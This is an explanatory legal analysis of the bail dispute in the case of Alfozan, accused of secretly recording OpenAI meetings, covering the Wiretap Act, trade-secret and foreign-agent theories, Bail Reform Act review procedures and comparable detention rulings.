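Prosecutors again cited the dozens of OpenAI recordings that investigators had allegedly found on his computer. At least one involved representatives of a foreign government. There were also AI-generated transcripts of some of the recordings, which Alfozan had allegedly sorted by date and content. Prosecutors wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" he "recorded many meetings that he had no authority to, and did not, attend", according to Focal News.

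The allegation that Alfozan did not attend many of the recorded meetings matters most for the criminal case, because the Wiretap Act's exception for participants would not cover those recordings. Prosecutors also say that nobody at OpenAI had given him permission. Calendars and door records should show which meetings he attended. Prosecutors wrote "many", not "all", so some of the files may be lawful under federal law.

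The transcripts are evidence of why he wanted the recordings. Transcribing audio with AI takes almost no effort, so the transcripts alone don't show much dedication. Sorting them by subject is stronger evidence, because a person who does that probably expects to look things up later. It would also help to know which AI tool he used. If he uploaded the audio to an outside service, OpenAI's confidential discussions left the company's control even if he never sent them to anyone.

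The foreign government's presence at a recorded meeting is weaker evidence of spying than it sounds. Techkoll's *Åklagare* (2026), a Swedish summary of reports by the New York Times and Bloomberg, describes the meeting as a briefing for a foreign government and lists customers and AI safety among the other subjects recorded. OpenAI's executives meet governments often, so anyone who recorded dozens of their conversations indiscriminately would probably record one such meeting. Someone recording for a foreign intelligence service would probably be more selective. The accounts do not name the government, and the recording could be stronger evidence if Riyadh has a particular interest in that government.

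The recordings also affect the argument about the plane tickets, which Alfozan bought on September 13. Prosecutors dated the recordings throughout September. If any of the secret ones were made before he booked the flight, he already had something to hide when he booked it. That would weaken the defence's point that there was no investigation to flee, though it would not show that he feared one. The dates on the audio files should show whether any were made before the booking.

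### Does the defence's "no new evidence" claim survive?

A week earlier, Rizk had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence for the trade-secret or foreign-agent theories. Bot Mutiny's account uses Rizk's wording, so prosecutors may have conceded less, though they are not reported to have denied what he said.

Prosecutors knew about the recordings before they lost the bail hearing. Techkoll shows that they had described them in a court filing by November 23, so Tse could take the recordings into account when he said the next day that the government had no spy story. Investigators may have found the files after the admission, which would then have been out of date by the hearing. Or they may already have had the files and not regarded them as evidence of theft.

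The part of Rizk's claim about Saudi Arabia is easy to reconcile with the recordings. To convict someone of acting as a foreign government's unregistered agent, prosecutors must prove that he agreed to work under that government's direction or control. Dozens of recordings of meetings would not prove this without some sign that an official had requested or received them.

The part about trade secrets is harder to defend. Under federal law, copying a trade secret without permission is a form of theft if the person has the necessary intent, and recording a confidential meeting could count as copying. Alfozan could have had that intent even if he meant to benefit only himself. Searchable transcripts of meetings he had no right to hear are at least some evidence that he planned to use what he learned.

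So both sides can be right, but on trade secrets only if "no new evidence" means no new evidence of what he did with the material or planned to do with it. Moon reported that prosecutors alleged he uploaded files to Dropbox, and the alleged upload is a natural place to look for such evidence. Dropbox can be used for private backup or for sharing files, and the company's records should show whether anyone else had access.

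The recordings bear on the bail decision because they give Alfozan more reason to flee, but they do not show that he could flee more easily. Showing that would require evidence of help from Saudi officials, and the government had no new evidence of such help.

### Why it matters which law prosecutors used

Alfozan's lawyer answered that he was complying fully with his release conditions and was not a flight risk. The strength of that answer depends on which of the Bail Reform Act's two kinds of "revocation" motion, found in different sections, the government used.

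| | Review of the release order (§ 3145) | Revocation for misconduct (§ 3148) |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge decides | Whether he should be free before trial at all | Whether he has broken a condition or committed a crime since his release |
| Who usually hears it | A district judge | The judge who released him |
| What prosecutors must show | That, more likely than not, no conditions would reasonably assure his return | Clear and convincing evidence of a broken condition, or probable cause to believe he committed a new crime. They must also show that no conditions would be enough, or that he is unlikely to obey them |
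| What full compliance is worth | Some evidence that he will come to trial | A complete defence |

Prosecutors very probably filed the motion under section 3145, though news accounts do not name the section. They filed it on the day Alfozan was due to leave jail, when he had barely had time to break a condition of his release, and neither KQED nor Focal News reported any alleged violation. They also referred to "the magistrate court", as lawyers would when writing to a different judge.

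On that route, a district judge who thinks Tse was wrong on November 24 can detain Alfozan even if he has obeyed every rule since. The judge can also count his good behaviour in his favour, because the judge must decide whether he will return for trial and his conduct on release is direct evidence of that.

By December 3, Alfozan's time at home provided only about eight days of evidence about whether he would flee, out of the fifty-six days between his expected release and the trial. Noorah, the Saudi student who fled from Portland, wore his monitor for months before cutting it off. But Alfozan's eight days are a little stronger as evidence than eight ordinary days would be, because he knew that a judge might soon send him back to jail. If he had already arranged an escape, he had a strong reason to use it before the hearing. If he had not yet arranged one, staying at home for a week shows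 very little.

### How a district judge reviews a release order

*United States v. Magdaleno* (2020), an order from the U.S. District Court in the same district, the Northern District of California, shows how the review works. It concerned Michael Cazares, an alleged gang member accused of stabbing another inmate in a county jail. Some legal databases list the order under his name, as *USA v. Cazares* (2020).

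Like Alfozan, Cazares had persuaded a magistrate judge to reverse himself. The judge, Nathanael Cousins, ordered Cazares held in August 2019 as a danger to the community, then agreed in April 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, to release him temporarily. The conditions were a $100,000 bond co-signed by his mother, 24-hour confinement in her house and location monitoring. Prosecutors filed a "motion for revocation", although nobody accused him of breaking those conditions. He could not have broken them, because District Judge Beth Labson Freeman put the release on hold while she considered the motion.

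Freeman reviewed the facts and the bail factors without deferring to Cousins. She heard from the lawyers and a representative of Pretrial Services, the agency that supervises defendants on release, and ordered Cazares to stay in jail. Her decision came nine days after the release order.

Freeman detained Cazares as dangerous, so the outcome of his case is a poor guide to Alfozan's. Cazares faced violent charges, had a long record and had committed offences in custody. Freeman's reasoning is more useful, and parts of it favour Alfozan. She gave "little to no weight" to the evidence of guilt and disregarded the government's suggestions that Cazares had committed other, uncharged crimes. A judge who took the same approach would not treat the possibility that Alfozan stole trade secrets as a reason to detain him, but could consider whether the prospect of that charge gave him a reason to flee.

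Freeman also observed, in the government's favour, that a location monitor shows where a defendant is but gives very little information about what he is doing or whom he is talking to. An ankle monitor would not reveal that Alfozan was asking a Saudi official for help to leave.

### Other defendants whose release prosecutors challenged

The closest comparison is Ahmad Abouammo, the former Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi Arabia obtain information about its critics. A magistrate judge in Seattle ordered his release with GPS monitoring, and prosecutors appealed to the San Francisco court where he faced charges. They argued that the Saudi security service might help him leave the country, according to BloombergQuint. They also cited suspected assets overseas and poor job prospects in the US.

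Courthouse News reported that District Judge William Alsup agreed with the magistrate judge but delayed the release for seven days so that prosecutors could appeal again. Abouammo later stood trial in San Francisco. The government's claim of Saudi help was better supported in his case than in Alfozan's, because prosecutors had charged him with acting as a Saudi agent. But unlike Alfozan, he was an American citizen and did not have a wife and baby in Riyadh.

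District judges have also reversed such orders. In San Francisco, Judge Charles Breyer overturned a decision to send Cankun He, a Chinese green card holder, to a halfway house, SF Public Safety News reported. A grand jury had indicted He for conspiring to rob a shipping firm of hundreds of iPhones, allegedly by holding the owner at gunpoint. In Virginia, a district judge reversed the release of Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst accused of leaking secret documents about Israel's war plans. According to The Intercept (2024), the judge accepted that Rahman could disclose more if freed.

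Prosecutors might most like to reuse the concern about further disclosures. They could argue that Alfozan remembers what he recorded and may have copies that the FBI has not found. But under *Twine*, he cannot be detained for that reason alone on the present charge, so the government has to persuade the court that he is a flight risk, which it failed to do with Abouammo.

### The December 3 hearing

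The latest published accounts, from KQED and Focal News, date from December 3 itself and describe the hearing as upcoming. They report no ruling and do not name the judge. A motion under section 3145 would ordinarily go to Chhabria, the district judge assigned to try the case.

Section 3145 also allows prosecutors to ask for different release conditions, so a judge who found Tse's November terms too weak could tighten them instead of jailing Alfozan. The judge could require him to put up more of his own money or forbid him to contact Saudi officials. Whichever side lost could appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which generally accepts a trial court's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong.

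The next reported date is the trial on January 20, 2027. If the judge sent Alfozan back to custody on December 3, he would be held for another 48 days before trial, about as long as he had already spent in jail.
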